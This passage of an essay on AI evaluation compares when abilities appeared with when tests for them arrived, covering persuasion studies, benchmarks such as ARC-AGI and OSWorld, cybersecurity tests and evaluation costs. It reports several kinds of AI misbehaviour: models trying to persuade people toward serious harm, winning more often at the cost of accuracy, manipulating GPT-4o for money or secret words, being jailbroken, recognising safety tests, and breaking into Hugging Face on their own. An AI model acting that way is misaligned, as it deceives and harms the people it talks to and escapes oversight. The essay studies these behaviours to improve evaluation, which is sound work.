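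In April 2024 Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for comparing how persuasive models are. They chose 28 topics on which few people have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote a claim for each side. People and five Claude models wrote arguments of about 250 words. Each reader rated a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument and rated the claim again, and an argument's score was the average change among three readers. In both size classes, each new generation of Claude scored higher than the last. The scores of Claude 3 Opus, released a month earlier, did not differ significantly from those of the human writers, who were not experts in persuasion.

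OpenAI built its own test from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* explains that human graders rate the persuasiveness of replies from models and people on a scale of 1 to 5. A model's percentile is the chance that a random reply from it scores higher than a random human reply. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles. GPT-3.5, from 2022, had reached only the 38th, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users*.

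That low score is hard to reconcile with Bai and colleagues' finding that the older GPT-3 was as persuasive as people. OpenAI took its human replies from a forum where people practise changing minds, which may have set a higher standard. Its graders also judged how persuasive a reply seemed, not whether it had changed their own opinion.

### Persuasive conversation

By April 2024, Salvi and colleagues had tested GPT-4 in debates with people, giving it personal information about some of its opponents. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared in *Science*, reports a far larger study. It tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. A model's effect is the difference in average final agreement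 between the people it tried to persuade and a control group.

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's views by 11.8 points on average. Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message that some participants read instead, by 41% for an earlier version of GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. About 40% of the earlier GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

The researchers also measured what made models more persuasive:

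| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 replies at each turn (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| OpenAI's newer training of GPT-4o (March 2025 against August 2024) | 3.5 |
| Giving the model personal information about the person | 0.4 |

To choose among replies, the researchers trained another model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Elicitation therefore matters as much here as it did for arithmetic and bug fixing. The gains came with lower accuracy. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under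 other instructions.

The conversation results also show that testing only one form of persuasion can mislead. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024) tested written messages on 25,982 Americans and found signs that larger models would soon stop producing more persuasive ones. That may be right about written messages, but it was a poor guide to how persuasive models would be in conversation.

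*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison from ordinary people to experts. In its four experiments, AI systems and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people. The AI systems' effect was 8.2 points larger than that of ordinary people, 5.6 larger than that of the top performers in a persuasion tournament, and 5.9 larger than that of professional fundraisers. It was also 4.6 points larger than that of elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and could win £1,000. Coaching them with the same AI reduced the difference only to 4.1 points.

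The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length. Normally it averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limits cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, those who made more claims persuaded more, which suggests that the AI won mostly by supplying more information.

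In another experiment, which used real money, people who talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave Save the Children an average of 14.7 pence more, out of a £1 bonus, than people who talked with professional fundraisers. But most of the effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. All the participants were online volunteers typing to strangers, so the results may not apply to conversations with a friend or a doctor, or to face-to-face meetings.

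### Willingness to persuade

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), which tests only a model's willingness to persuade. Its 600 topics range from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and serious crimes. The model under test is told to argue for a statement, while GPT-4o plays a person who disagrees. An evaluator model then decides whether each message is an attempt to persuade. Testing a model through its developer's servers takes about ten minutes.

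The evaluator agreed with the majority verdict of three human labellers on 84% of sampled messages. It did no better than chance at rating how hard a model was trying to persuade on a 100-level scale, so APE records only whether the model tried.

APE showed that GPT-4o tried to persuade people to commit seriously harmful acts on 59 of 100 topics, yet refused every request for direct help with the same acts. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reported that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted such persuasion on fewer than 10% of these topics, while Gemini 3 Pro did so on almost all of them. Gemini's rate fell to about 25% at a high reasoning setting.

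These results don't show whether the arguments would work on anyone. Kowal and colleagues note that it would be unethical to test this by trying to talk people into terrorism. They argue that a model's attempts still matter, because a message that fails with one person may succeed with another, and a model can cheaply send messages to huge numbers of people.

### Calculating the lag

In the table, "reusable" means that other researchers could repeat the test on a new model and compare the scores, even if they would need new participants.

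| Ability | Appearance date | Lag to first experiment | Lag to first reusable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive writing | GPT-3, May 2020 | 12 months (CSET, May 2021) | 47 months (Anthropic, April 2024) |
| Persuasive conversation | GPT-4, March 2023 | at most 13 months (Salvi and colleagues, by April 2024) | 28 months (Hackenburg and colleagues, July 2025) |
| Willingness on harmful topics | GPT-3, May 2020 | 12 months (CSET, May 2021) | 61 months (APE, June 2025) |

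For persuasive writing, the lag is one year if an experiment counts as a measurement, and almost four if only a reusable test does. Public evidence showed by May 2021 that text from GPT-3 could shift opinions, but until April 2024 nobody had a common scale to show whether the next model was better at it.

The row for willingness is the least certain. CSET found that GPT-3 needed little help to write messages denying climate change, but that is quite different from arguing for violence with a person who objects. GPT-3 also had no training in refusing requests, so its willingness wasn't an achievement. Companies later trained models to refuse, and the Gemini results show that a new release can undo that. Because willingness can come and go, testing it repeatedly is more useful than recording a single date when it appeared.

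Stricter pass marks give shorter lags. If passing Anthropic's test means matching ordinary writers, Claude 3 Opus was the first Claude model to pass, in March 2024, and the lag is one month. If a model has to beat elite debaters in conversation, the lag is at least seven months, because the models in that experiment were already talking to people around November 2025 and the results came out in June 2026.

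### Why reusable tests came late

A researcher can reuse the same programming problems on a hundred models, but each comparison of persuasion needs more people, because someone who has already discussed an issue with one model isn't a fresh subject for the next. Even OpenAI's test, which didn't require anyone to change their mind, used 3,000 human ratings.

The number of people depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ points between two models, at the usual 5% level of significance, each model needs roughly

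$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

people, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their answers. Suppose $\sigma$ is 20 points. A difference of 3 points then takes about 700 people per model, a difference of 1 point takes 6,400, and the 0.4-point effect of personal information would take 40,000. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people. Google ran into this problem with Gemini 3 Pro. Its tests suggested that the odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but as Kowal and colleagues point out, there were too few data points to establish it.

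Experiments on people also need ethical approval. Hackenburg and colleagues obtained it from Oxford, MIT and the UK's AI Security Institute for the 2025 study. Kowal and colleagues cite the severe ethical concerns over an experiment that researchers ran on r/ChangeMyView without the participants' knowledge or consent. Ethics and safety can also limit reuse of a finished study. The AI Security Institute doesn't allow its researchers to share most transcripts from the 2026 experiments, partly because the transcripts contain personal data and partly because someone could use them to train more persuasive models.

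### Models in place of people

One way to avoid these costs is to have a model judge the arguments. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2024) introduced a benchmark for persuasive language in June 2024, 49 months after GPT-3. However, language can be persuasive in style without changing anyone's opinion. Durmus and colleagues had tried using models as judges for Anthropic's study and found that the models' scores did not match people's well. They suspected that models favour their own arguments or agree too readily.

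In *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues instead used records of past debates and votes to test whether models can tell strong arguments from weak ones. This method needs no new participants, but a model that can recognise a good argument might be unable to produce one.

Other tests use a model in place of the person being persuaded. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays someone who has just received $100. Before OpenAI added its safety measures, o3-mini got some money in 79% of 1,000 conversations but only 9% of the total money. In MakeMeSay, a model tries to get GPT-4o to say a secret word without arousing suspicion, and o3-mini succeeded 73% of the time. These games are cheap to run and easy to repeat, so they can show that one model is better than another at influencing GPT-4o. But GPT-4o is a questionable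 stand-in for a wary human, because OpenAI had to withdraw one version in 2025 for agreeing with users too much.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, checked directly whether models respond to arguments as people do. They took 3,016 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView. In each pair, one reply had changed the original poster's mind, by the poster's own account, and the other had not. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

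$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases where model and human agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Since exactly half the replies had succeeded, $p_e$ is 50%. The best model, GPT-5.5, agreed with the posters 58.9% of the time, which gives a kappa of only 0.18. The worst, GPT-4o-mini, had a kappa of 0.08.

The models also differed greatly in how easily they were persuaded. Based on the published error rates, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 75% of the replies that had failed to persuade the real poster, while GLM-4.7 accepted about 27%. The same persuader could therefore appear much more or less effective depending on which model played its audience. Some of the disagreement between the models and people may arise because a poster might never have read a reply they didn't reward. But the models agreed with one another considerably more than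 with people, so random noise can't be the whole explanation.

### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* made persuasion one of its four tracked risks, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. It barred OpenAI from releasing a model that still scored above "Medium" after safety measures. The *GPT-4.5 system card*, from early 2025, rated that model Medium for persuasion.

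On 15 April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would handle the risk through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The announcement says the new list came from applying five criteria, but doesn't specify which of them persuasion fails. A tracked risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Propaganda usually works slowly, so it fits these criteria less easily than a biological weapon does.

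Critics objected that OpenAI was paying less attention to persuasion at the wrong time. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, said that it ignored the danger to children and to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies downgrading risks just as their systems came close to posing them. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review, objected that OpenAI had not even included persuasion in its research categories, which covered abilities it was still learning to measure.

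An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, thought the change was reasonable, arguing that persuasion is more ambiguous than the other risks and hard to evaluate before a release. OpenAI was also moving towards automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases, and tests on people did not suit that plan.

The later experiments partly support both sides. Hackenburg and colleagues showed in 2026 that researchers can measure persuasion precisely, and that AI had become more persuasive than human experts, at least in text. But they needed thousands of participants and about seven months, far longer than a company normally has before a release. The effects that remained months later were small, which makes sudden, severe harm from one conversation less likely, though the experiments don't show what many conversations might do. Dropping the category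 also removed a reason to keep checking. According to Goldman and Kahn, OpenAI said it would stop assessing models for this risk before release, so regular testing, which had taken years to begin, was due to end while the ability was still growing.

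## Abilities whose tests came first

The four abilities covered so far are a biased sample because they were chosen for how late their tests came. A fairer check needs abilities chosen for another reason, such as those measured by four famous benchmarks: ARC-AGI (visual puzzles), MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (expert science questions) and OSWorld (using a computer). This sample has the opposite bias, because it includes only abilities that already have a test.

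### Four tests that models failed at first

François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule, such as "objects fall down", turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old puzzles shouldn't help. Two people who tried the private puzzles solved 97% and 98% of them.

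*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3 solved none of the ARC puzzles when asked directly. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved 20% with a program that searched combinations of hand-written operations. Four years later the best score was only 33%, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold. Then, in late 2024, a contest team reached 53.5% by briefly retraining a model on each puzzle's examples. Soon afterwards a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 88%, at an estimated cost of $20,000 per puzzle. A version of o3 that OpenAI later released scored 53%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025).

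MATH came out in March 2021 with 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. In one problem, Tom has a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the task is to count the different pairs he can choose. The answer is 7. A computer grades the answers and gives credit only for an exact match. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) found in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* that models solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of the problems. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who disliked mathematics got 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

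Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that, if the trend they saw continued, a model would need about $10^{35}$ parameters to score 40% on the MATH benchmark. That is more than $10^{23}$ times as many as GPT-3 had, so they concluded that progress would require new algorithms. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1, which the company trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, solved 94.8% of the problems, while GPT-4o, without that training, solved 60.3%.

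GPQA followed in November 2023. Experts wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry so that a web search wouldn't give away the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts in the relevant field scored 65%, while skilled people from other fields scored 34% with web access and an average of over half an hour per question. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond, the 198 hardest questions, where guessing earns 25%. In September 2024, o1 scored 77.3%. The PhD experts OpenAI had recruited for comparison scored just under 70%, according to Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*.

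OSWorld, a benchmark from April 2024, has 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as a browser, an email client and a spreadsheet. The agent sees the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard. When it finishes, a script checks the state of the machine, for instance whether Amazon's cookies are gone from the browser. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.24%.

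Six months later Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first leading model to offer computer use in public beta. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) calls the feature "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and reports OSWorld scores of 14.9% from screenshots alone and 22.0% with more steps allowed. Anyone could therefore see on launch day how far the product was from human performance, whereas no such comparison existed for GPT-3's code in July 2020.

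In March 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a later version of OSWorld, and passed the human figure. *Introducing GPT-5.4* also shows that this date is uncertain, because scores depend on elicitation. OpenAI had first reported 64.7% for the older GPT-5.3-Codex, but the same model scored 74.0% once it received screenshots at their original resolution.

| Benchmark | Release | Best early score | Human score | Competent model |
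|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | November 2019 | 20% (2020 contest) | 97–98% | o3 preview, late 2024 (88%) |
| MATH | March 2021 | 6.9% | 40–90% | o1, September 2024 (94.8%) |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 39% | just under 70% | o1, September 2024 (77.3%) |
| OSWorld | April 2024 | 12% | 72% | GPT-5.4, March 2026 (75.0%) |

All four tests came out ten months to five years before competent models. A low pass mark can still make a lag positive. GPT-4, released in March 2023, did better on GPQA than skilled non-experts, so if matching them is enough to pass, the test came out eight months after a model that could pass it.

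Benchmark designers also help make these lags negative by looking for tasks that models fail. Hendrycks and colleagues turned to mathematics when large models had solved most other text benchmarks, and ARC-AGI's makers aim for puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, recalls that it used to be almost too easy to make a benchmark on which models started at zero. Because models fail such a test at first, it more or less has to come before the ability it measures. This method can't produce a test for an ability that models already have but no one has noticed.

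### What separates early tests from late ones

The next table compares these cases with the earlier four. Each range runs from the most negative lag to the most positive under the rules already used. The range for long tasks covers tasks that take a person 50 minutes or more, and includes RE-Bench.

| Ability | Lag in months | Can a computer check the answers? | Does each new model need new human subjects? |
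|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 1 to 61 | Mostly not | Yes, except for willingness |
| Situational awareness | −15 to 17 | Partly | No |
| Software agents | −12 to 16 | Yes | No |
| Expert science questions | −10 to 8 | Yes | No |
| Long tasks | −15 to 1 | Mostly | No |
| Using a computer | −23 to −6 | Yes | No |
| Competition mathematics | −42 to below 0 | Yes | No |
| Visual puzzles | about −60 | Yes | No |

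The upper end for mathematics is vague because models passed the reluctant student's score of 40% at some point between the releases of MATH and GPT-4o. The lag is negative whenever that happened, because models scored only 6.9% when MATH was released.

Under every rule in the table, the tests for visual puzzles, competition mathematics and computer use came before the abilities, and only the test for persuasion came after. For the other four abilities, the order depends on the rule. These results give little support to the claim that measurement generally trails capability, though eight hand-picked cases can't establish an average.

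A lack of foresight does not fully explain the lag. Researchers had foreseen both situational awareness and AI propaganda, but reusable tests of them still took well over a year to arrive. The year's delay after GPT-3 wrote its first programs is consistent with a lack of foresight, since someone has to think of an ability before writing a test for it.

Automatic checking fits the delays in the table better. A program can mark a new model's answers for puzzles, mathematics, science questions and computer use, and the longest delay for these is GPQA's eight months. Software agents fit less well, because SWE-bench checked fixes automatically from the start but has a delay of 16 months. That figure comes from waiting for people to remove its unfair tests.

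Whether a computer can check the answers also depends partly on how much work the designers do beforehand. A task like "tidy up this spreadsheet" isn't naturally checkable, but Xie and colleagues made such tasks checkable by writing 134 different evaluation functions. GPQA's multiple-choice answers are easy to check, but preparing the questions took a great deal of expert labour.

The need for human subjects explains much of the delay in testing persuasion, but not all of it. APE, which tests a model's willingness to persuade, needs no human subjects, yet it arrived 61 months after GPT-3. Tests of situational awareness didn't need them either. GPQA and OSWorld did need people to set a baseline, but one round of testing was enough.

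### Do benchmarks produce the abilities they measure?

Publishing a benchmark may help bring about the ability it measures, if developers train towards whatever they can score. The argument so far has assumed that tests have no such effect. If they do, a test that came before an ability is no sign that its designers foresaw the ability.

Wei's "verifier's law", from *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Reinforcement learning needs a way to reward good answers, so anyone who can check solutions to a task can also build a training environment for it. The most verifiable tasks have agreed right answers that a computer can check quickly, in bulk and with little noise, and a score that ranks attempts by quality. Wei predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. The AI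 researcher Andrej Karpathy similarly argues that developers can optimise directly for any verifiable task.

AI researchers and companies also tend to work on abilities that benchmarks already measure. Yao's essay *The Second Half* (2025) describes decades in which researchers invented methods to raise benchmark scores, then made harder benchmarks and started again. Companies use benchmark scores to choose training data and decide which version of a model to release, according to RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*.

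Some designers have wanted their tests to steer research. Chollet wrote in 2019 that the measure of ARC-AGI's success would be whether it diverted researchers' attention towards broader abilities. The 2024 contest offered more than $1 million in prizes and drew 1,430 teams. Seven well-funded start-ups told the organisers that they had shifted their priorities to work on ARC-AGI, and several large companies began internal projects. The best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the five-month contest. Another benchmark, MATH, came with 7,500 problems for training and a separate collection of about five million exercises.

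A small model makes the consequence clear. Let $T$ be the date of the test and $d$ the time developers need to train models to pass it. Let $S$ be the date on which the ability would have appeared anyway, as a side effect of general training. The ability appears at whichever comes first, $S$ or $T + d$, so

$$\text{lag} = T - \min(S,\ T+d) = \max(T-S,\ -d)$$

Suppose an ability would appear in January 2026 as a side effect of other training, and training towards a test takes two years. A test published in January 2023 brings the ability forward to January 2025, so the lag is minus 24 months. A test published in January 2027 comes after the ability has already appeared, so the lag is plus 12 months. In this model, a test can be late only if the ability appeared before anyone could train towards the test.

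Tests were mostly on time for abilities that companies clearly wanted their agents to have, such as fixing bugs and finishing long jobs. The tests that came late were for abilities that developers did not clearly seek. OpenAI had not set out to teach GPT-3 to program, there is no sign that it was trying to make GPT-4o more persuasive, and developers would rather their models could not recognise safety tests.

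But ARC-AGI is a problem for the strong version of the argument. It was public, easy to check and backed by prizes from 2020, yet four years of work aimed at it raised the best score by only 13 points. Either $d$ can be very long or the target helped little until better general methods arrived. Yao's essay suggests the second. Yao writes that a method designed for one benchmark might raise its score by 5%, while the next of OpenAI's reasoning models raises it by 30% "without explicitly targeting it". On that account, training on many checkable tasks improves performance on others, and no single benchmark accounts for much of the improvement.

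Aiming at a benchmark can also raise the score more than the ability. By 2024, contest entries had been scored about 10,000 times on the same 100 hidden ARC-AGI puzzles, and each score could reveal a little about the puzzles. When Chollet and colleagues released ARC-AGI-2, with new puzzles in the same format, the version of o3 that had scored 53% on the old puzzles scored 3%. The new puzzles are harder for people too, so the drop doesn't measure overfitting alone. Still, members of the public could solve them, and the winner of that year's contest scored only 24%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

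The table can't settle whether public benchmarks drove progress on these abilities, because tasks that are easy to check are easier both to test and to train on. Tests would then tend to come early for trainable abilities even if developers ignored public benchmarks. Commercial value could have the same effect, since firms would want software agents with or without SWE-bench. MirrorCode gives some evidence that abilities can develop without a public benchmark. Its tasks involve rebuilding programs, which is easy to check, and its designers estimate that models could already do some of them a year before the benchmark was public, though companies may have had similar private tests.

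Wei's own evidence has a related weakness. He observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and have been solved, but also that hard-to-verify benchmarks struggle to become popular. The record of solved benchmarks therefore contains few hard-to-verify tasks, which are needed to test whether easy verification helped AI solve the others.

### Cybersecurity, where some tests came early and others late

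Hacking skill includes at least two abilities, and benchmarks for them appeared at different times. Hacking contests supplied ready-made puzzles with planted weaknesses and known answers, so testers could start early. Other early benchmarks tested whether models could rediscover flaws that programmers had already fixed. Finding and using unknown weaknesses in a working system is much harder to test, and realistic benchmarks for it came later.

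By July 2026 evaluators were saying that models had outgrown the older tests. Armadin uses AI to test clients' defences, and its co-founder David Slater says in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that the company's agents surpassed every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks. By the last quarter of 2025 Armadin considered those benchmarks "totally saturated". The testing lab Irregular released a more realistic one in late June 2026, and others were developing their own. The replacement lag, from Armadin's judgement to Irregular's release, was six to nine months. Slater thought testers were still a long way from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

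The lag for attacks on real systems is harder to calculate. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face on their own during a safety test in July 2026. Irregular's benchmark came out a few weeks before the break-in. But the break-in shows only that the ability existed by then, and without earlier realistic tests nobody can say how long models had had it.

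Armadin's four-week result is the best support here for the causal reading, because its agents achieved it through extra training and human expertise. It also suggests that a high score on the older tests may mean little. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the benchmark.

Testers foresaw this risk, which OpenAI had tracked since the first version of its framework. The puzzles came first because their writers already knew the answers. There is no answer to check against for a flaw that nobody has found yet, and a realistic test also needs a copy of a company's systems that a model can attack without harming anyone.

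## Where the time goes when a test is built

In 2024, Apollo Research estimated that running models on a test accounts for perhaps 10% of the total effort and cost. It also estimated that one set of high-quality tests can take a small team several months of full-time work. Those months don't include the time before anyone decides to build the tests or the time before developers start using them.

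### Noticing and defining the ability

In May 2026 the AI researcher Lun Wang argued that test designers assume the next model will be a stronger version of the last, in which case they only need to make the existing tasks harder. But if a model gains a new kind of ability, its scores on harder versions of the old tasks may be only slightly better. Someone preparing to test a stronger GPT-2 in early 2020 would have written harder questions about language, and the scores would not have shown that GPT-3 could lay out a web page.

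Noticing a new ability can take days or years. Within days of getting access to GPT-3, outsiders discovered that it could write code, but its skill at multi-step arithmetic went unnoticed for about two years. Wang's argument fits coding better than arithmetic, because a test for the arithmetic already existed. It also doesn't explain the delays for persuasion and situational awareness, since researchers had foreseen both abilities.

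Once people have noticed an ability, they have to agree on what counts as having it. Apollo Research described setting clear capability thresholds and designing tests for them as a young area of research. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024, for example, provided for stronger safeguards at a level called ASL-4. The company was still "working on defining" the thresholds that would require those safeguards, so nobody could finish a test for them yet.

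Unclear definitions also make test results harder to use. Apollo Research got noteworthy results from OpenAI's o1-preview, but found it hard to draw firm conclusions from them or turn them into concrete recommendations for OpenAI.

### Writing the tasks and marking the answers

GPQA's 448 science questions cost about $100,000 to produce, or roughly $220 each. In *Successful language model evals*, Wei recommends at least 1,000 questions, and perhaps more for a multiple-choice test, because scores on small tests are noisy. If a model gets 70% right, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points on the 198-question GPQA Diamond and about 3 on a 1,000-question test. At GPQA's price, 1,000 questions would cost over $220,000.

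Some of the work comes after publication, when users find mistakes. In January 2026, ten months after publishing its time-horizon tasks, METR (2026) removed 15 of the original 170 and changed the definitions of 40 more, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or models could get credit without doing the work. That was about a third of the tasks, even though METR had built them carefully and timed people on many of them.

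Marking gets harder as models improve. Wei used to rely on Natural Questions, a set of questions with an answer key. He stopped when GPT-4 became so good that when it disagreed with the key, the key was more likely to be wrong. People could still correct that key by looking up the facts, but they may not be able to do this for the hardest tasks.

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, describe four ways in which the usual method can fail:

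- People can't reliably write questions that are hard enough for the best models.
- A model may propose a reference answer, but people have no practical way to verify it.
- People can't judge a whole answer, such as a very long proof.
- People can't tell a hard question from an ambiguous one.

Marro and colleagues think mathematics is already reaching this point. In about five years, its benchmarks went from school arithmetic to research problems that take experts hours or days. Software that checks formal proofs helps, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the question.

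One proposal is to have people check alleged errors instead of whole answers. A person may be unable to verify a 50-page proof, but can often check whether a single step flagged by another model follows from the step before. A confirmed error shows that the answer is wrong. If the models checking the answer find no error, it may still be wrong, and a better model might find the error later. The approach also requires tasks where a mistake can be shown with specific evidence, such as a counterexample or a failed software test. An essay on which research direction to choose may be bad advice without containing any mistake of that kind.

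### Timing people

Human baselines get expensive as tasks get longer. Suppose METR wanted to add fifty tasks that each take a person 32 hours, and to time two people on each:

2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 hours

That is 80 working weeks for one specialist. At $100 an hour it would cost $320,000, and at $300 an hour nearly $1 million. The calculation also assumes that every attempt succeeds. Only about half of the human attempts at METR's earlier tasks did, so getting two successful attempts at each task could take around 6,000 hours.

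Hiring more people shortens the wait, but not below the length of the longest task. A hundred specialists working at once could each finish a 32-hour task in four days. A one-month task would still take a month unless people could split it up, and then it wouldn't be a long task in METR's sense.

Testing for high reliability takes far more tasks. Someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised might care about 99% success rather than METR's usual 50%. In notes on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimated that this would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of task lengths. A simple calculation gives the same figure. A model that fails 1% of the time would pass 300 independent tasks in a row with a probability of

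$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

so a perfect score on 300 tasks is reasonable evidence that the true failure rate is below 1%. With fewer tasks, a model could get a perfect score by luck too easily. For eight-hour tasks, timing two people on each of the 300 would take 4,800 hours, for that one band alone.

Nearly every task would also have to be sound. If 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every model. Ninety-three developers had checked SWE-bench Verified, and at least 16% of its tasks were still flawed.

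A baseline is at least a cost that designers pay once, unlike the new participants that persuasion tests need for each model.

### Running the models

METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, though the scored runs should take only about a day. Staff first have to get access to the model and learn how it behaves. For an open model, they also need a host that runs it correctly and doesn't keep the private tasks. They try the model on a small practice set, choose a program to run it as an agent, and fix failures unrelated to its ability.

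Then they start about 1,000 runs on the real tasks. The software often breaks, so staff have to restart some runs, and they spend more time checking the results for cheating.

Waiting to be tested can take longer than the test itself. METR published its result for Claude Opus 4.5 25 days after the model's release, but its result for Gemini 3 Pro took eleven weeks. METR says that its capacity is limited and that it doesn't measure every important model. Early access can remove the delay. METR published its result for GPT-5 when the model came out, because OpenAI had let METR test it beforehand.

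Testers also have no clear way to tell when they have tried hard enough to elicit an ability. Apollo Research points out that nobody has a principled way to measure this effort. It compares the problem to jailbreaking, in which users get a model to ignore its safety rules. Companies test for this before release, yet users have jailbroken almost every recent model within hours or days. Two weeks of testing can show that a model has an ability, but failing to find the ability in that time is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

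### Publishing the results

Most published evaluations describe models that are already behind the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, searched a database of academic work and found 18,574 papers that tested at least one named language model. Many were in medicine, and others covered law, education, coding and science. For each paper, they compared the strongest model tested with the strongest model available at the time of the test.

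They measured the difference on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale where GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap in the 12,668 papers they could score was 10.45 points, compared with 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which were released nine months apart. The median gap was about 10.3 months by a rougher measure based on release dates.

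The gap was also widening by 4.07 points a year. In the first quarter of 2026, the most common main model in these papers was still GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Yet the conclusions in just over half of the abstracts were about "AI" or language models in general rather than the model tested.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Only 18% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could read gave the date of the test. For the rest, they assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a year instead reduces the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure. Researchers who record the date may also be more careful to choose a current model, so the true figure for all papers could lie anywhere between 3.52 points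 and the headline figure.

Gringras and Salahshoor compare models as of the estimated date of the test, so most of the gap in their main figure had opened before anyone submitted a paper and can't be blamed on slow journals. Researchers may have chosen an older model because it was cheaper or because they already had access to it. Review then adds to the delay, but the audit can't show by how much.

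Journal publication delays matter less for new benchmarks than for the studies that use them. SWE-bench and HumanEval, for example, reached other researchers as preprints. The median gap was 3.09 points in scientific reasoning and 12.63 in education, so a teacher reading the literature gets an older picture of AI abilities than a scientist does.

### From published test to routine test

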